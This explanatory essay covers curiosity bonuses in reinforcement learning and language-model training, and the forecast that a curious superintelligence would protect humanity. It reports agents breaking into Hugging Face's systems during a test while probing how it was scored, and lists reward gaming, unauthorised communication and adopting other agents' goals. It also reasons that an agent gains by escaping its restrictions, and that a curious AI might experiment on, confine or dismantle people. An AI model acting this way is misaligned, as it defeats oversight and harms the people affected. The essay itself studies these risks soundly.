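An agent that maximizes its average learning progress leaves at the value of n that makes this average largest. Ecologists use the same reasoning to predict when an animal should leave a half-eaten bush. The average prediction error is always ten times the average learning progress, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would leave at the same point.

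| Distance to the next toy | Visits to each toy | Share of each toy learned | Average learning progress | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other toy | unlimited | nearly all | falls toward 0 | falls toward 0 |
| 10 steps | 11 | 69% | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| 1 step | 4 | 34% | 0.069 | 0.69 |

In the closed room, the agent eventually learns nearly everything about its one toy. When the next toy is a single step away, the agent collects far more reward but leaves each toy after learning only about a third of what it could. Easy access to other toys can therefore change how thoroughly an agent explores, as well as where it goes.

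The distance to new toys also affects whether an agent stays at a noisy television. In the earlier example, an agent rewarded for prediction error moved to a television with an error of 0.5 and never left. It would still stay if new toys were ten steps away, because they would yield only 0.33 per step. If they were one step away, they would yield 0.69 per step, and the agent would do better to keep moving. So the agent stays partly because little else is available. An open network doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would still stay at a source of noise with an error above 0.69, and it could come across many more such sources there than in one room.

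The example assumes that all new things are equally learnable. On a real network, how learnable something is depends on who made it. Some people design pages to keep visitors there, and others might design them to attract curious agents. Strangers then do part of the arranging that a caregiver does for an infant, but they may not care how the agent turns out.

A designer can restrict the agent to approved sites or prevent it from installing new programs. Like a limit on running time, such a restriction doesn't make what lies beyond it less rewarding. Once the agent has learned nearly everything it is allowed to explore, it receives almost no reward for continuing there. It would then gain more from getting past the restriction, if it could find a way, than it would have at the start.

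Infants also outgrow their surroundings, but slowly enough for adults to respond. A baby usually takes months to get from crawling to walking, and parents can move the breakables in the meantime. Even so, new walkers stepped off large drops because they could walk but could not yet judge which drops were safe. An agent's reach can grow much faster, since one new password or program may give it access to thousands of places at once.

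A language model could check each new place or task before the agent reached it, much as *OMNI-EPIC* checks proposals against its archive. It would have to judge danger separately from interest, because people find many dangerous things interesting and write about them at length.

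## Curiosity bonuses in language models

In *OMNI* and its successor, a language model chose tasks for another agent. Researchers now also give curiosity bonuses to language models themselves, mostly while training them to solve maths problems. These models have no physical space or objects to explore, so the contrast with infants may not apply to them.

### Exploring in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. A program checks the final answer and gives the task reward, for example 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Training makes the tokens in answers that earn a high reward more likely.

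The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration is difficult for language models because they are rewarded only for the final answer, not for the steps leading to it. A model can also settle early on one way of solving problems and stop trying others. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with two curiosity bonuses.

One group of researchers first tried basing a language model's curiosity bonus on counts of similar answers. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted these lists into buckets, and gave a larger bonus to answers in rarely used buckets. Most answers landed in the same few buckets, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another. The researchers then used the model's own uncertainty instead, and compared this to early childhood, when curiosity drives learning without counting past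 experiences.

Their first bonus rewards the model for an answer it finds improbable:

bonus = −(1/T) × sum over all T tokens of log π(token)

Here π(token) is the probability the model assigned to that token, given the problem and the text so far. The bonus is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 90 percent, and 0.69 if it gave every token 50 percent.

On its own, this formula would reward nonsense. A model that picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would get a bonus of 11.5, far more than the 1 it gets for a correct answer. This resembles the noisy television problem, except that the model produces the noise itself. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus:

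total reward = task reward + ω × min(|task reward| / κ, α × bonus)

The constants are κ = 3 and α = 1. The weight ω falls during training. While ω is 1, the bonus can add at most a third of the size of the task reward.

| Answer | Bonus before the cap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every token at 90% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct, every token at 50% | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, every token at 90% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
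| Wrong, every token at 50% | 0.69 | −0.67 |
| Random text | 11.5 | −0.67 |

An unusual correct answer earns the most, and a confident mistake earns the least. No wrong answer can earn more than a correct one.

However, the cap is weaker than it looks. One of the two training methods that Dai and colleagues use, called GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and compares each answer with the rest of its group:

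advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight answers are wrong and there is no bonus, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. But if seven of them get a bonus of 0.1 and the eighth gets 0.3, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference and gives the eighth answer an advantage of about 2.6. Without bonuses, one correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage. When the model cannot solve a problem, the bonus can therefore provide the entire learning signal. This might push the model toward a new approach, but it would push the model toward random text just as strongly.

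### Disagreement about the score

The second bonus works with a training method called PPO, which includes a critic, a component that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will lead to. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, or heads, that make separate estimates:

bonus = standard deviation of the heads' estimates

This resembles the disagreement bonus of Pathak and colleagues, but the heads predict the task reward instead of the next observation. The model gets a bonus for writing something when the heads disagree about whether it will lead to a correct answer. Dai and colleagues cap this bonus too. They don't phase it out on a schedule, but it still shrank because the heads disagreed less as training went on.

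In a simplified setting, this bonus provably behaves like a visit-count bonus. The proof relies on each head training on a different part of the data. If every head trains on all of it, the spread in the proof is zero. The main versions with two and four heads trained on all the data, so the proof cannot explain their results.

### Small gains and some failures

Dai and colleagues trained a small model, with about four billion parameters, on roughly 17,000 maths problems, then averaged its scores on four sets of test problems.

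| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 9.2 |
| GRPO, no bonus | 48.2 |
| GRPO, improbability bonus at constant weight | 48.2 |
| GRPO, weight falling in a straight line | 48.7 |
| GRPO, full weight at first, then abruptly removed | 50.6 |
| PPO, no bonus | 46.5 |
| PPO, disagreement among 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO, disagreement among 4 heads | 48.5 |
| PPO, disagreement among 16 heads | 48.6 |

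Nearly all of the improvement came from the task reward. The improbability bonus added 2.4 points at best, and nothing when its weight stayed constant. It added 2.5 points on each of two 30-problem sets from AIME, a difficult American math competition, which is less than one extra problem per attempt at a set. The results include no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, and some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

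The bonus seems to have made the answers more varied. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 48.5 percent of the 2024 AIME problems at least once, compared with 41.9 percent without the bonus. The bonus also kept the model less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, whereas ordinary GRPO training left it about equally confident in both.

### Curiosity about what?

An infant watching a box is learning what the box will do. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including the curiosity-bonus pioneer Schmidhuber, object that the improbability bonus measures only how unusual a model's own output is. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves these predictions from what it observes, and chooses actions it expects to learn from. It must also keep what it has learned after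 the observations have left its context, the text it can take into account at one time.

The disagreement bonus comes somewhat closer to this definition, because the critic's heads predict whether the answer is right, and that is the only response the model gets from outside in a maths problem.

Many newer bonuses are still based on the model's output. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts a bonus from *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). The bonus is larger for answers whose internal activations are unlike those for the model's other answers to the same prompt. *ExTra* (2026) instead compares numerical summaries of the text, which requires no extra training.

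*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different kind of bonus. The model can use tools to consult a textbook while it works on a problem, and

total reward = task reward + β × bonus, if the final answer is correct

The model gets the bonus only if it has also used a tool successfully at least once. The designers reduce β during training. They added the bonus because a model may avoid the textbook at first, when it doesn't know how to use the tool, and again later, when it can solve more problems without help. The bonus rewards the model for opening the book whether or not the page contains anything new to it, so strictly speaking it isn't a curiosity bonus. A separate step gives less credit to tool calls that were clearly unproductive.

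Rewarding a language model for what it learns is harder. A model can improve its predictions as observations accumulate in its context, while its weights stay the same. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that rewards based on these improvements cannot in general identify how much information the agent has gained. They can in a restricted class of problems, which Amayuelas and colleagues describe as those where actions do not change the environment.

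Amayuelas and colleagues consider WorldLLM, a 2025 system, an example of what they have in mind. It keeps plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works and revises them after seeing what happens. It chooses its actions using only curiosity bonuses, with no task reward. Prediction error worked best as the bonus, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

### Choosing goals by predicted progress

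A language-model agent can also use learning progress to decide what to practise. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Growing a lion takes several steps, and it is impossible if the scene contains no water for the plants.

The agent had 25,000 goals. About 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 involved only grasping an object, 800 involved growing a plant, 175 involved growing a herbivore and 25 involved growing a carnivore. If the agent had spread its 500,000 practice episodes evenly across all the goals, it would have tried each one 20 times and spent 400,000 episodes on impossible goals.

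Instead, a second copy of the language model read each goal and predicted the agent's chance of success. Gaven and colleagues compared this prediction with one from an earlier version of the same copy:

learning progress = |predicted success now − predicted success earlier|

A goal scores 0.2 if its predicted success has risen from 30 to 50 percent or fallen from 80 to 60 percent, so the agent also returns to skills it is losing. A mastered goal and an impossible one both score about zero. The agent chose goals in proportion to these scores, but also picked some at random. The random share fell from 100 to 20 percent during training. As in *OMNI*, learning progress was not part of the agent's reward.

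Because the language model can recognise similar goals, an attempt to grow one animal also changes the predictions for similar animals. The agent can therefore estimate where it is improving without trying every goal. For goals the agent had never practised, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

The agent eventually succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every category of achievable goals, which no other method did without help from experts. A method that started with the goals already sorted into the right groups, including a group for the impossible ones, learned faster. The model had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

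This agent resembles Oudeyer's robot with the joystick and the crane more than the maths models do, because it spends its time where it is improving. But it can only choose from goals that researchers have written.

### What takes the place of the infant's constraints

Each of the infant's constraints has a rough equivalent in these systems.

| Constraint on an infant | Equivalent in maths training | When a model works for days with tools |
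|---|---|---|
| Attachment | task reward, which limits the bonus | the effects of the task reward remain |
| Fatigue | about 3,000 tokens per answer | the limit is far higher |
| Scaffolding | a fixed set of problems | people choose the task, but the agent can find much else |
| Social referencing | none, since the model only writes text | a person may have to approve actions |

During maths training, a language model is more confined than an infant, although artificial learners are usually pictured as having boundless curiosity. The model can't touch anything, choose its next problem or write beyond the token limit, and the curiosity bonus is small compared with the task reward. Some designers also match the difficulty of the problems to the model's ability, which narrows its exploration further.

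An infant's curiosity also continues all day, whereas the model gets a bonus only during training. In the most successful version of the improbability bonus, training continued for a while after the bonus ended. When people later use the model, its weights are fixed and no bonus is calculated, so any effect the bonus has on its behaviour comes from what it learned in training.

The equivalents are loose, especially the first. A distressed infant goes back to a caregiver who can help. The task reward keeps the bonus from dominating, but it doesn't bring a model back when something goes wrong.

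Most of these limits weaken or disappear when a model works for days with tools. A limit of 3,000 tokens would end the work almost at once, so designers have to raise it. A person still sets the task, but the model may come across files, programs and websites that nobody selected for it.

People can still approve the agent's actions, but this takes a lot of time. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each one, approving a day's actions would take 72 hours. The designers would have to let most actions through unchecked or have software decide which ones a person should see.

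The effects of the task reward persist, but they may not restrain exploration. If gathering information helps with the task, they encourage it.

### Looking for information without a bonus

Instrumental information-seeking, the only kind AIXI does, doesn't depend on a curiosity bonus. Suppose an agent must submit a file, and a checker accepts only one of two formats. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the file passes and loses 0.1 if it reads the instructions. Its expected reward is 0.5 if it guesses the format and 0.9 if it reads the instructions first, so it should read them even without a curiosity bonus.

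Now suppose the checker accepts both formats, and the only information in the instructions is which one is more common. Reading them lowers the agent's reward from 1 to 0.9, so an agent that maximizes only the task reward should skip them. An agent that also gets a curiosity bonus of 0.2 for learning something new would still read them, for a total of 1.1.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a similar test. Researchers give an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. They then remove the curiosity signal and see whether the preference disappears. If a model received its bonus only in training, there is no signal to remove afterwards, so researchers would have to train a second model without the bonus and compare the two.

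The word "curiosity" sometimes refers to seeking information as a means to another goal. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates a phone looks up information when it is uncertain while using an unfamiliar app. The information helps it use the app, and the agent gets no separate reward for learning.

Agents without a known curiosity bonus also differ in how readily they investigate what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In more than 90 percent of attempts at one set of everyday computer tasks, agents saw a description of a command that would return the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent. In another set, they found the solution in about 80 percent of attempts and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 percent.

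Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect to need and mostly ignore surprises. The experiment can't rule out that training against cheating made some agents leave the planted solutions alone. But the agents' behaviour also depended on how much reasoning they did. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning effort from low to high, without retraining it or giving it a bonus, the share of attempts in which it used a planted solution rose from 11 to 37 percent.

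In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: earning reward in unintended ways, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Neither METR's main findings nor OpenAI's list mentions a curiosity bonus in the agents' training. This doesn't rule one out, but the agents wanted to pass the test, which gave them a reason to investigate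 the scoring even without a bonus.

An agent may still explore after its curiosity bonus is removed, because information can help it complete its task. This instrumental information-seeking can last longer than curiosity. A learning-progress bonus fades when an agent stops learning, but an agent with an impossible task never gets the success that would end its search. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

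A designer could give such an agent a reason to stop that is unrelated to curiosity. Suppose the agent gets 1 for passing and 0 for failing or giving up. If there is no penalty for trying, it should continue as long as it has any chance of passing. If it instead gets 0.1 for reporting that it is stuck, it should stop once its chance of passing falls below 10 percent. This reward could partly substitute for fatigue, but only if the agent can estimate its chances. It would give up on difficult tasks it could have solved if it underestimated them, and would keep searching when it should stop if it overestimated them.

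## The forecast that a curious AI would protect people because they are interesting

Researchers usually give an agent a curiosity bonus to help it learn, but Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to keep people safe. When he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would probably be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Fortune (2023) reports that he thought people were probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. According to a Reuters report that Dezeen cites, he offered curiosity as an alternative to programming an AI with morality, and called it the best idea for AI safety he could come up with.

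He made much the same argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk said that people could not expect to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, but could try to give it the right values. He argued that an AI curious about the universe would want to know where humanity was going, so humanity would continue to expand. He also thought robots would interest it less than people because robots are all the same.

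In December 2026, on a podcast for the American magazine Tablet, Musk talked about giving AI good values directly. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he wanted both humanity and AI to flourish, and thought a pro-human AI could help people do so. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he said AI should share American values such as freedom of thought. Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports his suggestion that aliens might not have made contact because people may be too primitive to interest more advanced life. A superintelligence might find people uninteresting for the same reason, though Musk wasn't talking about AI when he said this.

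Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised some of the first curiosity bonuses, also expects curious AIs to be interested in people, but not forever. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Juergen Schmidhuber*), he said they would at first be fascinated by life and want to understand it completely, along with the history of civilization. Once they understood it, he said, they would lose interest and learn most from others of their own kind. In *Falling Walls*, published in Scientific American, he writes that some AIs will stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it, but most will be more interested in space.

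He gives a separate reason not to fear this loss of interest. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that people are not very interested in ants, yet they don't set out to kill them all, and many ants remain. This is almost the opposite of Musk's argument, since the ants survive without people finding them interesting. They are safe only as a group, because people destroy ant nests when they build houses. In an undated summary of another interview, VoiceRank attributes to him the stronger claim that AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and motivated to protect life.

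### The steps of the argument

Musk's version needs four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI will value learning about the universe for its own sake.
2. It will learn more from humanity than from anything else it could do with the same matter and energy.
3. This will remain true for as long as people need protection.
4. It will learn most by leaving people alive, safe and free.

If all four are true, the AI has a reason to protect people. That reason must also outweigh its other goals.

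The first premise would also have to hold for every AI powerful enough to do serious harm. Schmidhuber himself says in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that attempts to ensure there are only friendly AIs "seem doomed", because many users will give AIs goals that partly conflict with those of humans.

Musk's comparison with asteroids only partly supports the second premise. It may show that people are more interesting than the other things already in the solar system, but a superintelligence could also make new things. Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives, and that an AI that found identical robots dull could build varied ones.

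### A robot surrounded by moving spheres

Perhaps the best evidence for Musk's view comes from Kim and colleagues, whose simulated robot learned to pay attention to lifelike movement without being told to. The robot stood in the middle of a room and could only turn or stay still. In each quarter of the room, one or two spheres moved in a different way, and the robot could see only one kind of movement at a time.

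In the mixed room, one sphere stood still, one moved back and forth between two places, and one moved at random. The last quarter of the room had an animate behaviour, one that imitated living things. Depending on the run, a sphere visited several objects, chased another sphere, played peekaboo with the robot, or copied another sphere's movements after a delay. Each of the four behaviours had a regular version and a more random one. The spheres had no faces, so the robot could tell them apart only by how they moved.

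The robot learned to predict the movements. Its bonus was the version of learning progress that compares the current model with a slowly updated average of earlier ones. With each update, the average moved 0.05 percent of the way toward the current model. The random sphere brought almost no bonus, and the motionless one soon brought none. A chase brought a bonus for as long as the robot was getting better at predicting it.

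The robot looked at the animate spheres much more than at the random one. A regression on 371 runs with various bonuses suggests that it spent roughly three times as long on them, whereas a robot that turned at random spent slightly less time on them than on the random sphere. The researchers had not programmed the robot to prefer animate things.

However, the extra attention often came in an early burst and faded once the robot could predict the animate spheres, which fits Schmidhuber's forecast better than Musk's.

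Kim and colleagues also used small rolling robots to show similar movements to twelve adults. The adults preferred the animate movements too, and their attention followed a pattern similar to the simulated robot's. The researchers consider this pilot too limited to show which bonus best describes people.

The simulation was also simplified. The robot received the positions of the spheres directly, so it did not have to recognise them in images, and the researchers told it which spheres' movements depended on each other. Their performance graphs show the best five of ten runs. More importantly for the forecast, the robot could not take a sphere apart or build a more interesting one. Like Musk's comparison with asteroids, the experiment shows only what a curious agent prefers among things that already exist. The robot preferred movements that were complicated but learnable, and a machine could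 provide those as well as a living thing could.

### What each bonus would favour

Kim and colleagues gave the same robot other bonuses, and most of them made it less interested in the animate spheres. They also tested it in a noisy room with three random spheres and one animate behaviour. The table shows how many of the eight animate behaviours led to each kind of failure. "Stuck on noise" means that the robot favoured the random spheres clearly more than a robot that turned at random would. "Indifferent" means that its preferences in the mixed room were close to those of a robot that turned at random. The last column shows how accurately it predicted movements after training in the noisy room, where 1 is the accuracy of the robot that turned at random.

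| Bonus | Stuck on noise | Indifferent | Accuracy in the noisy room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, averaged earlier model | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 13.8 |
| Learning progress, fixed earlier model | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2.5 |
| RND | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.59 |

The highest accuracy figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3, but the pattern of attention is clear enough. With a prediction-error bonus, the robot always got stuck on noise, as agents do in the noisy television problem. People are unpredictable too, so a superintelligence with this bonus would get some reward from watching them. But it could get more from a random number generator, which also takes far fewer resources to run than a city.

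A novelty bonus favours variety, whether or not there is anything to learn from it. RND often favoured the random spheres because they appeared in the widest range of positions. Billions of people provide a great deal of variety, but so does a screen of random dots. A novelty bonus that resets every episode, like the one in *Never Give Up*, could keep an agent interested in people indefinitely, but it would also renew the agent's interest in everything else.

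With the disagreement bonus, the models never settled on the same guess about the noise, and the robot usually got stuck.

Only the version of learning progress that uses an averaged earlier model reliably led the robot to the animate spheres. This bonus supports the second premise better than the others do, but it counts against the third because it disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn.

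### More interesting things than people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the forecast in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they ask what would happen if an AI valued symmetry instead of truth or curiosity. They answer that it could rearrange the atoms in people and their factories into things that are more symmetrical, or that produce symmetrical objects more efficiently, even though people are fairly symmetrical and already make many symmetrical objects such as wheels.

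Even if people were the only source of the symmetry the AI wanted, it might clone the most symmetrical ones and store them using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chicken farming, where farmers bred hens to lay more eggs and kept them in very unpleasant conditions because that was cheap. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about the hens themselves.

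*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* applies similar reasoning to curiosity. An AI that found minds fascinating could build new minds to study, and human minds would almost never be the most fascinating ones possible. An AI that cared about history could keep a digital record of people instead of keeping them alive.

Musk's argument is stronger for curiosity than for a love of symmetry, because an AI can work out in advance what a perfectly symmetrical object looks like but can't learn much from something it can already predict. People are the result of a long history that the AI did not design, so they may contain information that it could not easily produce itself. This gives it a reason to study people before replacing them. But it could keep much of this information in records, and it could start new processes whose outcomes it couldn't predict, such as the evolution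 of new organisms.

The AI might also learn more from experiments than from leaving people alone. The robot in Kim and colleagues' room could only watch, but an agent that can intervene can find out how people would behave in situations that rarely arise, such as complete isolation or the sudden loss of a city's water supply. Human scientists are curious about such things too, but ethical rules prevent them from doing many of the experiments, and a curiosity bonus contains no such rules.

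"Understanding the universe" might also mean being able to predict it accurately, which is a different goal from learning new things. An agent with a learning-progress bonus needs something left to learn, but one rewarded for accuracy does better in a simpler world. Mowshowitz points out that it is easiest to predict where humanity will go if it goes nowhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would be curious for curiosity's sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they describe someone who notices an odd patch of ground, digs it up just to see what is there and finds treasure. An AI could learn from such cases that odd patches are sometimes worth a quick look, and investigate them without valuing the discovery itself. An AI limited to this instrumental information-seeking would study people only as far as they helped or hindered its other goals. They think this is the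 most likely outcome, but accept that a language model might come to value exploration for its own sake, as people do.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to seek the truth doesn't make it robustly care about the truth. A model trained with a curiosity bonus might likewise learn useful habits of investigation without valuing what it discovers.

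### A subject that keeps changing

A defender of the forecast can reply that there is always more to learn about people. People keep writing books, founding cities and changing their politics, so a learning-progress bonus for studying them need not fade to zero. Musk's point about an AI that wants to know where humanity is going fits this reply.

Suppose an agent is studying a society. Each step of study removes 10 percent of its prediction error, and new events then add 0.02. The error settles at 0.2, where the agent learns exactly as much at each step as the society adds:

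0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The agent then gets a bonus of 0.02 per step for as long as the society keeps changing at this rate. This holds only if the new events are learnable, unlike lottery results.

Whether this is enough to protect the society depends on the agent's other options. Suppose it could take the society apart and use the material for a single project with an immediate bonus of 5. It could also replace the society with something that changes faster and gives a bonus of 0.03 per step, or disturb the society with experiments, which might raise the bonus from 0.02 to 0.04 per step. The table gives the discounted total for each option.

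| What the agent does | Total with γ = 0.99 | Total with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the society alone | 2 | 20 |
| Takes it apart for one project | 5 | 5 |
| Replaces it with something that changes faster | 3 | 30 |
| Disturbs it with experiments | 4 | 40 |

We made up these numbers to illustrate where the reply works and where it fails. If the only alternative is the single project, a patient agent leaves the society alone and an impatient one destroys it. Patience therefore helps Musk's case, because destroying people would also destroy everything the agent could have learned from them later. But it doesn't help when another option gives a larger bonus at every step. With all four options available, the patient agent experiments on the society, and the impatient one takes it apart.

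Even if a curious agent preserves a society because it is interesting, that reason doesn't extend to everyone in it. After seeing how a thousand people respond to an event, the agent would usually learn little from seeing how another person responds, so it might need only a small part of the population. Curiosity would also give it no reason to prevent suffering unless suffering made people less informative, and a war can produce more new and learnable events than a long peace.

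Curiosity might protect people's freedom somewhat better. Imprisoned people have fewer chances to invent things or start movements, so an agent that wanted to see what a society would do next could have a reason not to confine everyone. But its experiments would give better results if it controlled people's surroundings, and whether it preferred to leave people free or control them would depend on what it still had to learn.

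### What a child's interest in people includes

Schmidhuber compares curious AIs with children. In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that babies learn mostly by inventing their own experiments, as little scientists, and learn "rather little from the parents". This account leaves out the adults who provide the toys babies experiment with.

He gives parents a larger role in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. He says that children should be free to explore, but that they learn values when their parents punish them for burning ants with a lens. In his example, curiosity does not protect the ants. A child who is interested in them may burn them to see what happens, so the parents have to teach the child not to.

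A child needs people as well as finding them interesting. In the Strange Situation, many babies cried and searched for their mother when she left, even though the toys were still there. Their mother was the most familiar person they knew, so they weren't looking for something new. Distress brings an infant back to a familiar caregiver, whereas a learning-progress bonus falls as an agent gets to know someone.

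Kim and colleagues' robot had no such need. Once it could predict an animate sphere, it looked elsewhere, and it would have lost almost nothing if the sphere had then disappeared. One sphere played peekaboo, hiding when the robot looked at it and coming out when the robot looked away, a little like a parent responding to a baby. But in the regression that pooled all the bonuses, this sphere drew no more attention relative to noise than one that went from object to object.

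If an AI had something like distress that only people could relieve, it might keep coming back to them, as the simulated infants did, even after it had learned all it could. But it would then need people mainly for its own relief, and it might keep a few close by and prevent them from leaving, much as an upset baby clings to a tired parent without considering what the parent needs.

In the February 2026 interview, Musk said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, that humanity is "your daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. This appeals to a child's loyalty instead of its curiosity. But infants depend on their parents for protection, and the forecast requires the AI to take the parent's role and protect people who are far less powerful than it is. Parents look after a baby because they care what happens to it, even when it does nothing new.
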